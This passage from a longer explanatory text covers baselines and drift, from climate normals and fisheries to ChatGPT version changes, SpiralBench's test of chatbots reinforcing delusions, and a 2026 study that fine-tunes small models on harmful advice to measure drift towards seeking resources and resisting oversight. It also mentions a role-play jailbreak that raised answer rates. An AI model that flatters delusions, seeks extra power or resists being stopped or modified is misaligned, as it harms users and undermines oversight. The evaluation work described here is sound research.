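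Every anomaly falls by 0.9 °C, the difference between the two averages. The rise from 1980 to 2020 is 1.2 °C in both columns, or 0.3 °C per decade, because subtracting one anomaly from another cancels out the base.

The description of a single year can change, though. The year 2000 was warmer than normal by the old base and cooler than normal by the new one. Both statements are correct, because the old base compares the year with a fixed past and the new base compares it with present conditions. If a map shows below-average temperatures in blue, switching to the newer base will add blue where the normal has risen. Someone who compares an old map with a new one could mistake this for cooling.

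The constant also differs from place to place. When the United States moved its base period from 1981-2010 to 1991-2020, normals rose considerably in the South and Southwest but fell in parts of the north-central states. The new base period does not alter the trend at any station, but it can change which areas appear warm or cool on a map for a given year.

Even a renewed normal lags behind the current climate. The midpoint of 1991-2020 is the end of 2005, so if the invented station keeps warming at 0.3 °C per decade, we would expect 2026 to be about 0.6 °C warmer than the station's normal.

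Price statisticians use "base" to mean either the year in which an index is set to 100 or the basket of goods it tracks. Changing the year divides every value by the same number, so it does not affect percentage changes, just as a new reference period does not affect a temperature trend. Renewing the basket, however, changes the measured rate of inflation. The same distinction applies to AI benchmarks. Reporting scores relative to a newer reference system only subtracts a constant from each score, while replacing the questions can change which models appear to have improved.

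### Correcting a station's record

A temperature record shows how the climate has changed only if its measurements are comparable over time. Readings may jump when a station moves from a roof to a field or its operators replace the thermometer, even if the climate has stayed the same. Climate scientists call the correction of these jumps homogenisation.

WMO's *Climate data homogenization* describes the usual method. Analysts first read a station's history for changes in equipment, location or procedure. They then build a reference series, usually a weighted average of neighbouring stations, and subtract it from the station's own readings. Real warming affects the whole area, so most of it disappears from this difference, while a change at the station remains as a sudden jump. The analysts decide which jumps are genuine breaks and adjust the data.

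Suppose a station read 0.4 °C above its neighbours until it moved in 1995, and 0.2 °C below them afterwards. Analysts can lower every reading from before the move by the difference, 0.6 °C, to make the earlier readings comparable with those from the present site. Without this correction, a real warming of 0.6 °C since 1995 would not appear in the station's record.

This method has the same weakness as NAEP's check for drifting questions. If every station in a region receives the same new thermometer in the same year, their readings shift together and the differences between them show no break. WMO's *Managing changes* therefore recommends running the old and new instruments in parallel before the switch. This overlap, which is possible only while the old instrument still works, measures the correction directly, as NAEP's 1988 experiment did, without relying on neighbouring stations.

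### When each generation starts from its own normal

In 1995 the fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly described how a moving baseline can hide a long decline. In his account, each generation of fisheries scientists treats the size of fish stocks at the start of its careers as the natural level and judges later changes against it. By the time the next generation begins work, the stocks have shrunk further, and their smaller size becomes the new baseline. Pauly called this shifting baseline syndrome.

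Suppose a fish stock starts at 100 and loses a fifth of its fish over each generation of fishers, falling to 80, 64, 51 and 41. A 20% loss might look tolerable to each generation, but the total loss over four generations is 59%. Real differences between generations can be much larger. When researchers asked fishers about their best day's catch of Gulf grouper, a large reef fish, old fishers reported catching up to 25 times as many as young ones. Few of the young fishers realised that large species had ever been common. Memories of a best day are a rough measure and may favour exceptional catches, but it would be hard to explain a gap that large by memory alone.

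Pauly's argument is compatible with renewing a baseline, provided the older records stay in use. Weather services renew theirs every decade and can still track warming because they keep the original readings and continue to report against 1961-1990. In fisheries, the older figures had often dropped out of use, so nobody could add up the successive losses.

A fixed period can also begin too late. Some warming had already occurred by 1961-1990, so that base understates the total since industrialisation. For the Paris Agreement's temperature targets, WMO instead uses 1850-1900 as the base, and 2020 was about 1.2 °C warmer than that period. In Stockholm University's *SMHI revised definition of the climatological normal*, Nina Kirchner and Alasdair Skelton expected the new normals to make climate change harder to explain to the public. They urged scientists to make clear that the 1.5-degree goal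 refers to 1850-1900, not to any 30-year normal.

A developer who compares each AI model only with its predecessor risks the error that Pauly described. If ten successive releases each lose 2 points on a safety test, the total loss is 20 points, but each comparison shows a loss of only 2, which may be within the noise. A comparison with a fixed date, such as some companies have written into their AI safety rules, could reveal the whole decline if the developer has kept the original test and its results.

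## The same chatbot service tested on two dates

People who test a commercial chatbot from outside may not know when it has changed, because the provider can alter the model or the software around it and keep the same name. Two research teams, one in 2023 and the other in 2025, compared versions of ChatGPT from a few months apart, and both found very large changes. How much of each change came from the chatbot depends on which questions the testers chose, how they scored the answers and how they accessed the model.

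### A test in which every answer was yes

In 2023 many users were convinced that GPT-4, the stronger of the two OpenAI models behind ChatGPT, had got worse since its release. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) reported figures that seemed to confirm it. The paper compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and of the older GPT-3.5. This was possible because OpenAI still offered both versions of each model through its API, which lets other software send requests to a model. One task consisted of 500 questions such as "Is 17077 a prime number?", with an instruction to think step by step and then answer yes or no. The March version of GPT-4 got 97.6% right and the June version 2.4%, while GPT-3.5 improved from 7.4% to 86.8%.

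All 500 numbers were prime, as Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* On such a test, a model that always says "prime" gets full marks and a model that always says "composite" (not prime) gets none. Suppose a model calls a number prime with probability *g*, whatever the number is, and a share *s* of the test numbers are prime. Its expected accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy} = s\,g + (1 - s)(1 - g)$$

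When every number is prime, *s* is 1 and the accuracy equals *g*. A model whose *g* fell from 0.976 to 0.024 would therefore reproduce the published fall exactly, even if it could not tell primes from composites on either date.

| Share of primes in the test | Accuracy when *g* = 0.976 | Accuracy when *g* = 0.024 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 0% | 2.4% | 97.6% |

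With only composite numbers in the test, the same change of habit would have looked like a huge improvement.

Narayanan and Kapoor tested the models on composite numbers, which the original experiment had left out. They generated 500 composites in the same range as the primes, 1,000 to 20,000, each the product of two primes, and excluded any with a factor below 30 so that a model could not identify a composite from its last digit. The March version of GPT-4 classified almost all of them as prime, and the June version classified almost all of them as composite. GPT-3.5 did the reverse. In the transcripts they read, the models usually listed the divisors to check and then rejected them all without doing any division. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that all four versions were "equally awful" at the task and guessed based on tendencies acquired in fine-tuning.

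### What the revised figures add

Chen and colleagues then revised their paper. They added 500 composite numbers to the 500 primes and ran the test with and without the instruction to think step by step.

| GPT-4 version | Without step-by-step instruction | With it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 59.6% | 84.0% | 24.4 points |
| June 2023 | 51.0% | 51.1% | 0.1 points |

A model that gives a default answer regardless of the number should score about 50% in every cell of this table, and the June version's scores are very close to that. With the instruction, it called 98.7% of the 1,000 numbers composite. It correctly identified only 12 of the 500 primes, or 2.4%, the same as in the first version of the paper.

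The March version fits the guessing explanation less well, because 84.0% is far above 50%. If it still recognised 97.6% of the primes, it must also have recognised about 70% of the composites, but Narayanan and Kapoor had found that it recognised hardly any.

The two results are compatible because Narayanan and Kapoor used only hard composites, while Chen and colleagues drew theirs from all composites, most of which are easy. Between 1,000 and 20,000, about 67% of composites end in an even digit or a 5. A person who called numbers with those endings composite and everything else prime would get all 500 primes and about 337 of the 500 composites right without doing any division. That comes to 84%, the March version's score. The score therefore shows that the March version could separate many easy composites from primes, but not that it could carry out a proper test for primes.

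The sample replies in the revised paper's appendix are mixed. Asked about 4,323, the March version correctly divided by 3 to get 1,441 and by 11 to get 393, but it wrongly wrote that each division left a remainder and called the number prime. Its reply about 19,997 was much better, dividing by every odd prime up to the square root and giving each quotient to two decimal places. Narayanan and Kapoor had quoted an earlier reply about the same number in which the model skipped the divisions, and had said that printing every remainder would be clear evidence of reasoning. The new reply comes close to that standard, though it is only one run.

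So they are right in their main criticism, that the fall from 97.6% to 2.4% does not measure a loss of skill. Their claim that the versions were equally bad holds for hard composites but not for the easier mixture in the revised test, where the March version did much better when told to reason. The two versions were 8.6 points apart without that instruction and 32.9 points apart with it, so most of the difference lies in how they responded to it. In the original test, the March version's replies averaged 821 characters and the June version's averaged 3.8, about the length of a bare yes or no.

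This is mainly a change in behaviour. The table covers only two prompts, so it doesn't show whether a third prompt would have brought the reasoning back.

A second mathematical task in the revised paper avoids the problem of yes-or-no answers by asking how many "happy numbers" lie in a short interval. A number is happy if adding up the squares of its digits, and repeating this with each result, eventually gives 1. For example, 19 leads to 82, then 68, then 100, then 1. With the step-by-step instruction, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% in March to 35.2% in June. Without it, accuracy rose from 27.0% to 32.0%, so whether the model appeared to improve or decline depended on the prompt. For most intervals, the June version answered that there was exactly one happy number.

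### When formatting decides the score

Code generation was the other task on which GPT-4 appeared to get worse. The researchers gave the March and June versions 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a website that checks programming exercises automatically. They asked for "the code only" and submitted each reply unchanged. LeetCode accepted 52% of the March version's replies and 10% of the June version's. The June version had started putting three backtick marks and the word "python" around its programs, which makes code display neatly in a chat window but stops it from running.

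After Chen and colleagues removed everything that was not code, the result changed direction:

| Version | Accepted as sent | Accepted after removing extra text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 52% | 52% |
| GPT-4, June | 10% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5, March | 22% | 46% |
| GPT-3.5, June | 2% | 48% |

LeetCode accepts a program only if it passes the site's tests, so Narayanan and Kapoor were not quite right to complain that the original paper did not check whether the programs were correct. But a correct program with extra marks around it also failed, so the score combined correctness with formatting. A customer whose software passes replies straight to a compiler needs the figures in the first column, because the June version did break something for that customer. The second column is a better guide to whether GPT-4 got worse at programming, and it shows no sign of a decline. With only 50 problems,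 however, it is weak evidence of progress. The standard error of the 18-point gain is nearly 10 points if we treat the two sets of results as independent.

Formatting could also favour the newer version. In another test, GPT-4 answered questions that require facts from several Wikipedia passages, using LangChain, a framework for building applications on language models. Its score rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June. LangChain required replies in a particular format, which the March version often failed to use, so the software returned an error even when the model had found the right answer. Test software that relies on one model's way of writing can make a change of model look much better or much worse than it is.

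In the most extreme case, the researchers asked GPT-4 to read 200 abstracts and answer yes or no in square brackets. By their scoring, the March version followed the instruction 99.5% of the time and the June version 0.5%. In the example they print, the June version did put its answer in brackets but capitalized the first letter. GPT-3.5's improvement on the prime numbers also partly reflects how the answers were scored. In March it tended to answer "No" first and then reason to the conclusion that the number was prime, and the researchers counted the opening "No" as its answer.

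Other changes are harder to explain by formatting. The researchers put 100 sensitive questions to the models and read every reply themselves. GPT-4 directly answered 21 questions in March and 5 in June. When they wrapped the same questions in a well-known jailbreak, a prompt that asks the chatbot to play an amoral character, GPT-4 answered 78 in March and 31 in June. GPT-3.5 answered 2 of the plain questions in March and 8 in June, but with the jailbreak it answered 100 and 96, so testing with plain questions can reveal little about how a model responds to such attacks.

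An average can also hide much of the change. Between March and June, GPT-4's accuracy on an American medical licensing exam fell about 4 points, from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. The June version corrected some earlier mistakes and made new ones. GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its answers to an opinion survey over the same period, whereas two runs of a single version differed on only 2.8% or 7.0% of answers, depending on the version. Ordinary randomness therefore doesn't explain most of that change.

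### Names that move

Chen and colleagues could separate these effects because they tested dated snapshots of each model. Many developers instead use an alias, a name that the provider may switch to a newer version. The alias gpt-5-chat-latest, for example, pointed to whichever GPT-5 snapshot ChatGPT was using at the time, so two people who requested it a month apart may have tested different models.

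Such updates are common. On 10 February 2026, OpenAI changed GPT-5.2 Instant, the ChatGPT model that answers without a separate reasoning stage, but developers still accessed it as gpt-5.2-chat-latest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality*. In May, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant, also without changing its name, according to its *Model Release Notes*. Both updates were meant to improve the style of replies, and the May update was also meant to reduce long or bullet-heavy answers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the February update "not a huge change", but the LeetCode results show that small changes in style can affect benchmark results.

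An alias suits a tester who wants to know how the current product behaves, because it points to the model users receive. A tester needs a snapshot to find out whether a particular model has changed or to reproduce an earlier result. Because the model behind an alias can change, the test date is needed to identify which model was tested.

### A test for chatbots that encourage delusions

In 2025, newspapers reported on people whose long conversations with chatbots had fed delusions or conspiracy theories. Sam Paech, an independent researcher, built the SpiralBench benchmark to measure chatbots' tendency to do this. In each of 30 conversations of 20 turns, the language model Kimi K2 plays a trusting user who is open to strange ideas, and the chatbot under test replies. GPT-5 judges the replies, marking instances of protective behaviour, such as contradicting a false belief or suggesting professional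 help, and of harmful behaviour, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true. It rates the strength of each instance from 1 to 3.

The benchmark combines these marks into a safety score from 0 to 100. When the benchmark launched, GPT-5 had the highest score, 87, and a version of DeepSeek's R1 scored 22.4, according to The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking*. OpenAI offered more than one model under the GPT-5 name, so this score should not be read as the chat version's.

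SpiralBench is harder to freeze than a list of prime numbers because only the opening message of each conversation is fixed. After that, the simulated user responds to whatever the chatbot has just written, so even two runs of an unchanged model can contain different questions.

In early October 2025, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, including Paech, used a version of this test on two ChatGPT models, GPT-4o and GPT-5 (*LLM Spirals of Delusion*, 2026). They ran 14 of the 30 opening messages with both models, once through the API and once through the ChatGPT website, which made 56 conversations. For the website conversations, research assistants opened new accounts and copied every message across by hand. Two assistants and GPT-5 each marked every reply.

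The team compared its October API results with those SpiralBench had recorded in mid-August. GPT-4o had hardly changed, but the ratio of harmful to protective behaviour in gpt-5-chat-latest had gone from about 10:1 to about 1:10 under the same model name.

These ratios compare two kinds of behaviour within one run, so they do not mean that harmful behaviour fell to a tenth of its earlier level. They also depend on the judge. The comparison uses GPT-5's marks, but human graders' marks gave a smaller October ratio of about 2.6 to 1, with averages of 5.05 for protective behaviour and 1.95 for harmful behaviour. Both GPT-5 and the human graders scored protective behaviour higher than harmful behaviour in October.

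### Whether the two runs match

Kirgis and colleagues compared only the opening messages used in both runs, removing the other 16 from the August results. Both runs had 20 turns, with Kimi K2 as the user and GPT-5 as the judge. The lists of behaviours differed slightly, since SpiralBench also marks claims of consciousness and the later study did not. It is unclear from the paper whether the team had the August replies marked again or reused the original marks. If they reused the original marks, an unnoticed change in the judging could account for part of the difference.

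GPT-4o provides a partial check. If the judge had become more lenient towards every model, or the simulated user less inclined to delusion, GPT-4o's results should have moved as well. The check is less likely to reveal a judge that over-credited protective behaviour, because GPT-4o showed almost none through the API (0.29 by the human marks), and GPT-5's replies would give such a judge much more to credit. The team also reached GPT-4o through an alias, chatgpt-4o-latest, so it was not a fixed reference system. It seems unlikely, though, that a change in the model cancelled out a change in the judge or simulated user.

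Better evidence comes from OpenAI itself. On 3 October 2025 the company updated ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5 Instant, to improve its responses to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares this version with that of 15 August on the same tests. The scores are the share of replies that did not break OpenAI's rules:

| Test | 15 August version | 3 October version |
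|---|---|---|
| Mental health (delusions, psychosis, mania) | 0.273 | 0.926 |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 0.507 | 0.976 |
| Instructions for self-harm | 0.805 | 0.890 |
| Extremism | 0.933 | 0.925 |

The first two tests did not exist when the August version came out, so OpenAI ran them on that version later. An outsider with only an alias cannot make this side-by-side comparison. The largest changes are in the areas the update was meant to improve, so a general change in judging is an unlikely explanation.

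The size of the improvement is less certain. OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the older model scores low by design and almost any different model would do better. The company notes that the error rates do not represent ordinary use.

Kirgis and colleagues probably detected the October update, although they date their tests only to "early October" and some could have taken place before it. Their comparison supports the claim that the service behaved very differently on these 14 scenarios under the same name. It can't show how much the risk fell for ordinary users, and it is not good evidence of a secret change, since OpenAI described the update publicly later that month. Testers can't apply the August result to a later model just because the name is the same. But the result remains informative about the August model, and it helped to reveal that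 the service had changed, so Kirgis and colleagues go too far in concluding that safety benchmarking is "practically for naught" when a product can change the next day.

### The API and the website

Kirgis and colleagues also found differences between the API and the ChatGPT website in the same month. According to OpenAI, the API models they used were meant to let developers evaluate what ChatGPT users receive. These are the averages from the human graders, with higher numbers for more frequent or stronger behaviour:

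| Model and route | Harmful behaviour | Protective behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, API | 12.70 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o, website | 7.40 | 2.39 |
| GPT-5, API | 1.95 | 5.05 |
| GPT-5, website | 2.26 | 3.22 |

How much better GPT-5 appears to be than GPT-4o depends on whether the models are tested through the API or on the website. Through the API, harmful behaviour is 6.5 times lower and protective behaviour is 17 times higher. On the website, harmful behaviour is 3.3 times lower and protective behaviour is only a third higher, a gain smaller than its standard error. A tester who used only the API would correctly conclude that GPT-5 was safer in these conversations, but would greatly overstate the improvement for website users.

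For GPT-5 alone, the gap between the two routes could be chance, because each average comes from only 14 conversations. The gap is clearer for GPT-4o, which suggested outside help about 40 times as often on the website as through the API. Averages also don't show when a behaviour occurs. On the website, the two models suggested seeking help a similar amount overall, but GPT-4o's suggestions peaked at the fourth turn and then became less common, while GPT-5's increased as the conversation went on. The later suggestions would be more useful to someone whose condition was getting worse.

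### The same weights, served differently

Even a snapshot guarantees only that the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, stay the same. Other software usually processes a user's request before it reaches the model, and the reply afterwards. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) describes several parts of this system that can affect a reply. The provider may add a hidden standing instruction, filter the output, search the web or change how the model chooses among possible words. It may also run the model on different hardware, or use quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory. Providers rarely disclose these details. In 2025 OpenAI also said it might send sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to another model, so someone who selected GPT-4o on the website could receive some replies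 from a different model. Kirgis and colleagues found no indication that this happened through the API.

Two accounts by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, show how such changes can look like a decline in the model. In September 2025 the company traced weeks of complaints to three faults in its servers. The first sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to machines set up for much longer texts, affecting 0.8% of that model's requests at first and 16% in the worst hour at the end of August. The second occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies, and the third interfered with selecting the most probable next word.

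A benchmark could easily miss the routing fault. A run of 100 questions would include, on average, fewer than one affected request at the initial rate and 16 in the worst hour, so the result would depend on when the tester ran it. Repeating the whole test immediately would reduce ordinary noise but could still miss a fault that came and went.

In April 2026 Anthropic explained what had caused another round of complaints, this time about Claude Code, its programming tool. It had lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that discarded earlier reasoning during a session, and added an instruction to keep replies short. Anthropic reported that the API was not affected. A developer who ran a frozen benchmark through the API would therefore have missed the decline that Claude Code users were right to complain about, so a test of a product has to use the same software that its customers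 use.

### When the older model disappears

A provider can also remove a snapshot. Neither version of GPT-3.5 that Chen and colleagues tested is still available, as Michaelov and colleagues note, so nobody can repeat that half of the study. The original GPT-3 models are also unavailable, so research that used them cannot be repeated either.

A chatbot service can retire a model quickly. OpenAI withdrew o3 and GPT-4.5 from ChatGPT in May 2026. In a notice dated 23 November 2026, listed in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, it gave 23 December as the target date for removing GPT-5.6 Sol from ordinary chats, with continued access for some customers. These dates apply to ChatGPT, and a model can remain in the API after it is removed from ChatGPT. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. Those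 models could in principle be tested again later, but outside researchers would still need access to them.

Chen and colleagues published the replies they collected, so anyone can still rescore them, but asking new questions requires a working model. Narayanan and Kapoor could test the snapshots on their 500 hard composite numbers only because OpenAI still offered them.

A tester who expects to compare results later can choose a model with published weights and keep a copy. Michaelov and colleagues advise recording the software and hardware as well, since these can also change the output. For commercial models, they suggest that providers let users select an exact version, keep old versions available for a reasonable period and give credible assurances that nothing has changed. To their knowledge, no provider offers all of this. Until one does, they recommend reporting at least the approximate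 version and the date of every test, so that readers know when they should not expect the same behaviour.

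## A fixed test calibrated on deliberately altered models

The largest changes that outside testers found in ChatGPT in 2023 and 2025 were too big to be noise. Smaller changes are harder to judge, and a test that shows no change is reassuring only if we know how large a change it could have missed. Jerry Kaplan, who teaches computer science at Stanford University, tried to work this out for one behavioural test in an October 2026 working paper, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. Kaplan treats the test like a laboratory scale. It should read zero when nothing has changed and respond when somebody alters a model by a known amount.

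### The questions and the two models

To test for self-interest, Kaplan wrote 30 questions that give a model a chance to seek more resources, access or autonomy than its task requires. Another 30 questions, on oversight, test whether the model would accept being stopped or modified by its operator. Another model rewrote each question, which Kaplan calls a stem, in six ways, making 180 prompts on each topic. The test also includes 35 clearly harmful requests, without paraphrases, from the public benchmark HarmBench.

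A judge model, Llama 3.3 70B, labels each reply as aligned or not aligned. A reply is aligned if the tested model turns down the extra resources, accepts the oversight or refuses the harmful request. Hedged replies to the self-interest and oversight questions count as not aligned. Drift is the percentage-point difference between two versions' rates of aligned replies.

Kaplan chose self-interest and oversight after a pilot that covered seven kinds of behaviour. Harmful training lowered the pilot's overall score by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, but the self-interest score fell by about 18. A benchmark that reports one average can therefore miss a change confined to one part. Kaplan then wrote new questions, because a measure that researchers pick for its large effect often shows a smaller one the next time. On the new questions, the self-interest score fell by 12 points.

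The two models are small and anyone can download them. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B can write out its reasoning before it answers, and users can switch this off. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has no separate reasoning stage. Kaplan says that the judge, Llama 3.3 70B, comes from a different model family than both, but it is closely related to Llama 3.1 8B and could share some of its biases.

### Comparing a model with itself

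In Kaplan's null test, every version of each model answered every prompt twice. On self-interest, the differences between the two sets of answers averaged 0.6 points across 40 combinations of model and settings, and a typical difference was about 3 points in size. By chance alone, about one 95% interval in 20 should exclude zero. Two of the 40 intervals did for self-interest, one for oversight and none for harmful requests.

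These repeated answers also show where the noise comes from. When the judge scored 600 replies a second time, it gave 98.5% of them the same label. In comparisons between versions on self-interest, the judge accounted for 2 to 16% of the variability and the models' own randomness for 73 to 96%. The rest came from changes that affected some questions more than others. Adding questions would therefore improve precision much more than using a steadier judge would. But these figures don't show that the judge's labels are correct, because a judge that makes the same mistake every time adds no noise.

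### Known doses of harmful advice

To create drift of known strength, Kaplan fine-tuned both models on 6,000 medical questions with answers. The dose was the percentage of correct answers that Kaplan replaced with subtly harmful answers to the same questions, and it ranged from 0% to 100%. The amount of training was the same at every dose, so a difference from the 0% version can be attributed to the harmful content.

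The 0% version is a better reference than the original model because fine-tuning itself has side effects. Training on only correct advice lowered Llama's refusal rate on HarmBench by 19 points, and Qwen's by 31 points with reasoning off. If the original model were the reference, this drop would also be counted as an effect of the harmful advice.

### The uncertainty of a paired difference

Kaplan compares versions prompt by prompt, and a simpler example shows what this gains. Suppose a model failed 40 of 200 safety questions last year and its successor fails 52 of the same 200. The successor fails 22 questions that the older model passed and passes 10 that the older model failed. Let $d_i$ be 1 for a new failure, −1 for a repaired one and 0 for a question with the same result both times. The standard error of the average difference $\bar d$ over $n$ questions is

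$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i (d_i - \bar d)^2}{n(n-1)}}$$

Here $\bar d$ is 12/200, or 6 points, and the standard error is 2.8 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the change is 6 points plus or minus 5.5. If we treat the results as two independent samples, as in the textbook calculation for the refusal example, the standard error is 4.2 points and the interval is 6 points plus or minus 8.2, which easily includes zero. Even the paired result is borderline, since an exact calculation from the 32 questions that changed gives a 5.0% probability of a split at least this uneven by chance.

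Pairing helps here because the two models failed 30 of the same questions. If their failures were unrelated, the models would share only about 10, and the paired interval would be as wide as the unpaired one.

The formula also assumes that the questions are independent, but six paraphrases of one question are not. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* reports a reading test with several questions per passage on which the correct standard error was three times the simple one. In Kaplan's data, the similarity of the paraphrases multiplied the variance by up to three. Kaplan therefore drew whole stems at random, with all their paraphrases, repeated this 10,000 times, and calculated intervals from how much the drift varied.

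### Detection limits

Kaplan defines the minimum detectable drift as the change that a test would detect 80% of the time at the usual 5% level. It equals 2.8 standard errors. In the example with 200 questions it is 7.8 points, so a real change of 6 points would go undetected more than 40% of the time. These are the limits for three of Kaplan's comparisons, in percentage points:

| Comparison | Self-interest | Oversight | Harmful requests |
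|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on, 75% dose against 0% | 3.2 | 5.7 | 14.7 |
| Qwen, reasoning off, 25% dose against 0% | 8.0 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Llama, 0% dose against the original model | 10.8 | 11.3 | 19.6 |

With reasoning on, Qwen gives the aligned answer to about 95% of the self-interest prompts, so its results vary little and a small drop is detectable. Llama gives the aligned answer only about 63% of the time, and its results vary more. Detecting a change half as large takes four times as many stems. To detect a 5-point drift in self-interest in Llama, or in Qwen with reasoning off, Kaplan would need 50 to 140 stems instead of 30. The HarmBench set has only 35 questions, so it can miss changes that most users would consider serious.

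Averaging several answers to each question also lowers the limit. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier answers, because this changes the behaviour being tested and can increase the differences between questions.

Comparing models on very rare failures requires far more data. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a failure rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model.

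When a comparison shows no significant drift, Kaplan states how much drift the 90% interval still allows. For Qwen at the 75% dose with reasoning on, the measured drift in self-interest was −1.2 points with an interval from −2.9 to +0.9, so a drift of more than 3 points is unlikely. At the 25% dose with reasoning off, the drift was −4.7 points with an interval from −9.2 to +0.3. That result isn't significant either, but the true loss could be as large as 9 points.

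The 3-point bound is probably too tight, however, because the interval does not allow for differences between servers. The original Qwen's readings differed by up to about 3 points between the servers Kaplan rented, and in the tests with reasoning on, the versions trained on different doses ran on different servers. A change in conditions could therefore look about as large as the smallest drift the test can detect.

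### What reasoning hid

Qwen's answers seemed to withstand a great deal of harmful training as long as it reasoned first. With reasoning off, the same weights shifted steadily. The table gives the drift in self-interest from the 0% version, in points:

| Harmful share of training data | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not tested |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not tested |
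| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

The pattern was the same on new medical questions, where Qwen at the 75% dose gave harmful answers to 2% with reasoning on and 42% with it off. Kaplan also measured how far the model's internal activity had moved in a direction associated with power-seeking. At the 75% dose, it had moved 71% of the way to its position at 100%. This measure is sensitive but not specific to harm, because training on correct advice alone had moved the activity about twice as far as the harmful content then did.

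A ceiling effect can explain only part of the gap between the losses with reasoning off and on. Reasoning pushes every version towards a perfect score, which leaves less room for differences. With reasoning off, the 75% dose lowered the aligned rate from 87.8% to 57.4%, which multiplies the odds of a misaligned answer by a little over 5. With reasoning on, the 0% version scored 96.6%. If the harmful training had multiplied the odds by the same factor there, the rate would have fallen to about 84%, a loss of 12 points that the test would easily have detected. The measured loss was about 1 point.

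Kaplan found that even reasoning limited to 256 tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, reduced the drift at the 75% dose from 21 points to 5. Filling the same space with repeated dots left a drift of 15 points, though Kaplan considers the evidence that filler has an effect uncertain. The model did not appear to be hiding bad intentions, since misaligned reasoning came before an aligned answer in only 6 of 349 replies at the 75% dose.

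Kaplan suggests two other explanations. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have mainly changed the answers Qwen gives without reasoning. Reasoning may also bring back the effects of the developer's original safety training. Training on examples that include reasoning would test the first explanation, but Kaplan has not done this.

The handling of unfinished replies also affected the result. In the main experiments, Kaplan discarded replies that ran out of space before reaching an answer and asked the question again. A later experiment instead cut the reasoning off at 4,096 tokens and made the model answer, and a drift of about 4 points became detectable at the 75% dose. Replies with the longest reasoning seem to show more of the drift, so discarding them made the model look steadier than it was.

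### A baseline recorded under one setting

Suppose a tester recorded a self-interest score of 95.6% for the original Qwen with reasoning on. A company later offers the same model with reasoning off to save time and money, and it scores 82.8%. The score would have fallen by about 13 points although the weights had not changed.

The opposite mistake, always testing with reasoning on, is more dangerous. The tester would find no change in the 75% version, while customers who use it with reasoning off would receive aligned answers 30 percentage points less often than from the 0% version. Kaplan recommends testing both ways and reporting how much reasoning the model was allowed. If the old record covers only one setting, the tester can run the reference system again in the other. Without a working copy of that system, the baseline supports conclusions only about the recorded setting.

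### Whether a constant judge's errors cancel

Kaplan argues that a judge need not be more capable than the models it scores. If its biases are the same before and after a change, they cancel in the comparison. This is true of some errors. Let the true rate be the share of answers that are really harmful. Sensitivity is the share of those that the judge recognises, and specificity is the share of acceptable answers that it passes. According to a standard formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026),

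$$\text{judged rate} = (\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1) \times \text{true rate} + (1 - \text{specificity})$$

Subtracting one judged rate from another removes the last term, but the factor in front of the true rate still shrinks the difference. Kaplan's judge labelled as harmful 77% of the medical answers known to be harmful and none of the correct ones, so the factor is 0.77. With reasoning off, it labelled 54% of Qwen's answers harmful at the 100% dose, which would correspond to a true rate of about 70%.

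The cancellation also requires the judge to be equally accurate on both models' answers, and freezing the judge does not guarantee this. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), two judge models marked biology answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate, but one judge put it 12.7 points behind and the other 11.5. Both judges were much worse at assessing Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Two versions of one model usually answer more alike than models from different companies, so Kaplan's comparisons are probably safer than this one, but an update that changes a model's style could still cause the same problem.

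Comparing a model with itself cannot reveal such an error, although Kaplan cites the zero readings as evidence that the judge's errors cancel. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026), Kaplan's earlier paper developing the method, notes that the expected difference between two samples from one model is zero "for any judge, however biased". Better evidence comes from a second judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which rated the stored replies from 1 to 7. Its ratings show the same pattern on self-interest, including the large drift with reasoning off and almost none at the 75% dose with reasoning on.

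Some answers don't fit any of the judge's categories. Kaplan's judge had to label even replies that misunderstood the question, such as those that treated it as a question about the user. Excluding replies that took no position removed 10 to 17% of the paired replies for Qwen with reasoning off and 24 to 30% for Llama. This reduced the drift at Qwen's 75% dose only from 30.4 to 27.5 points, but three of Kaplan's weaker results were no longer significant.

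A complete blind spot is worse, because a judge that never detects a certain kind of failure reports zero cases of it before and after a change, and no statistical correction can recover the difference. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle customers' transactions, describes a batch in which a judge reported no defects and human reviewers confirmed 23.

### When the judge itself is updated

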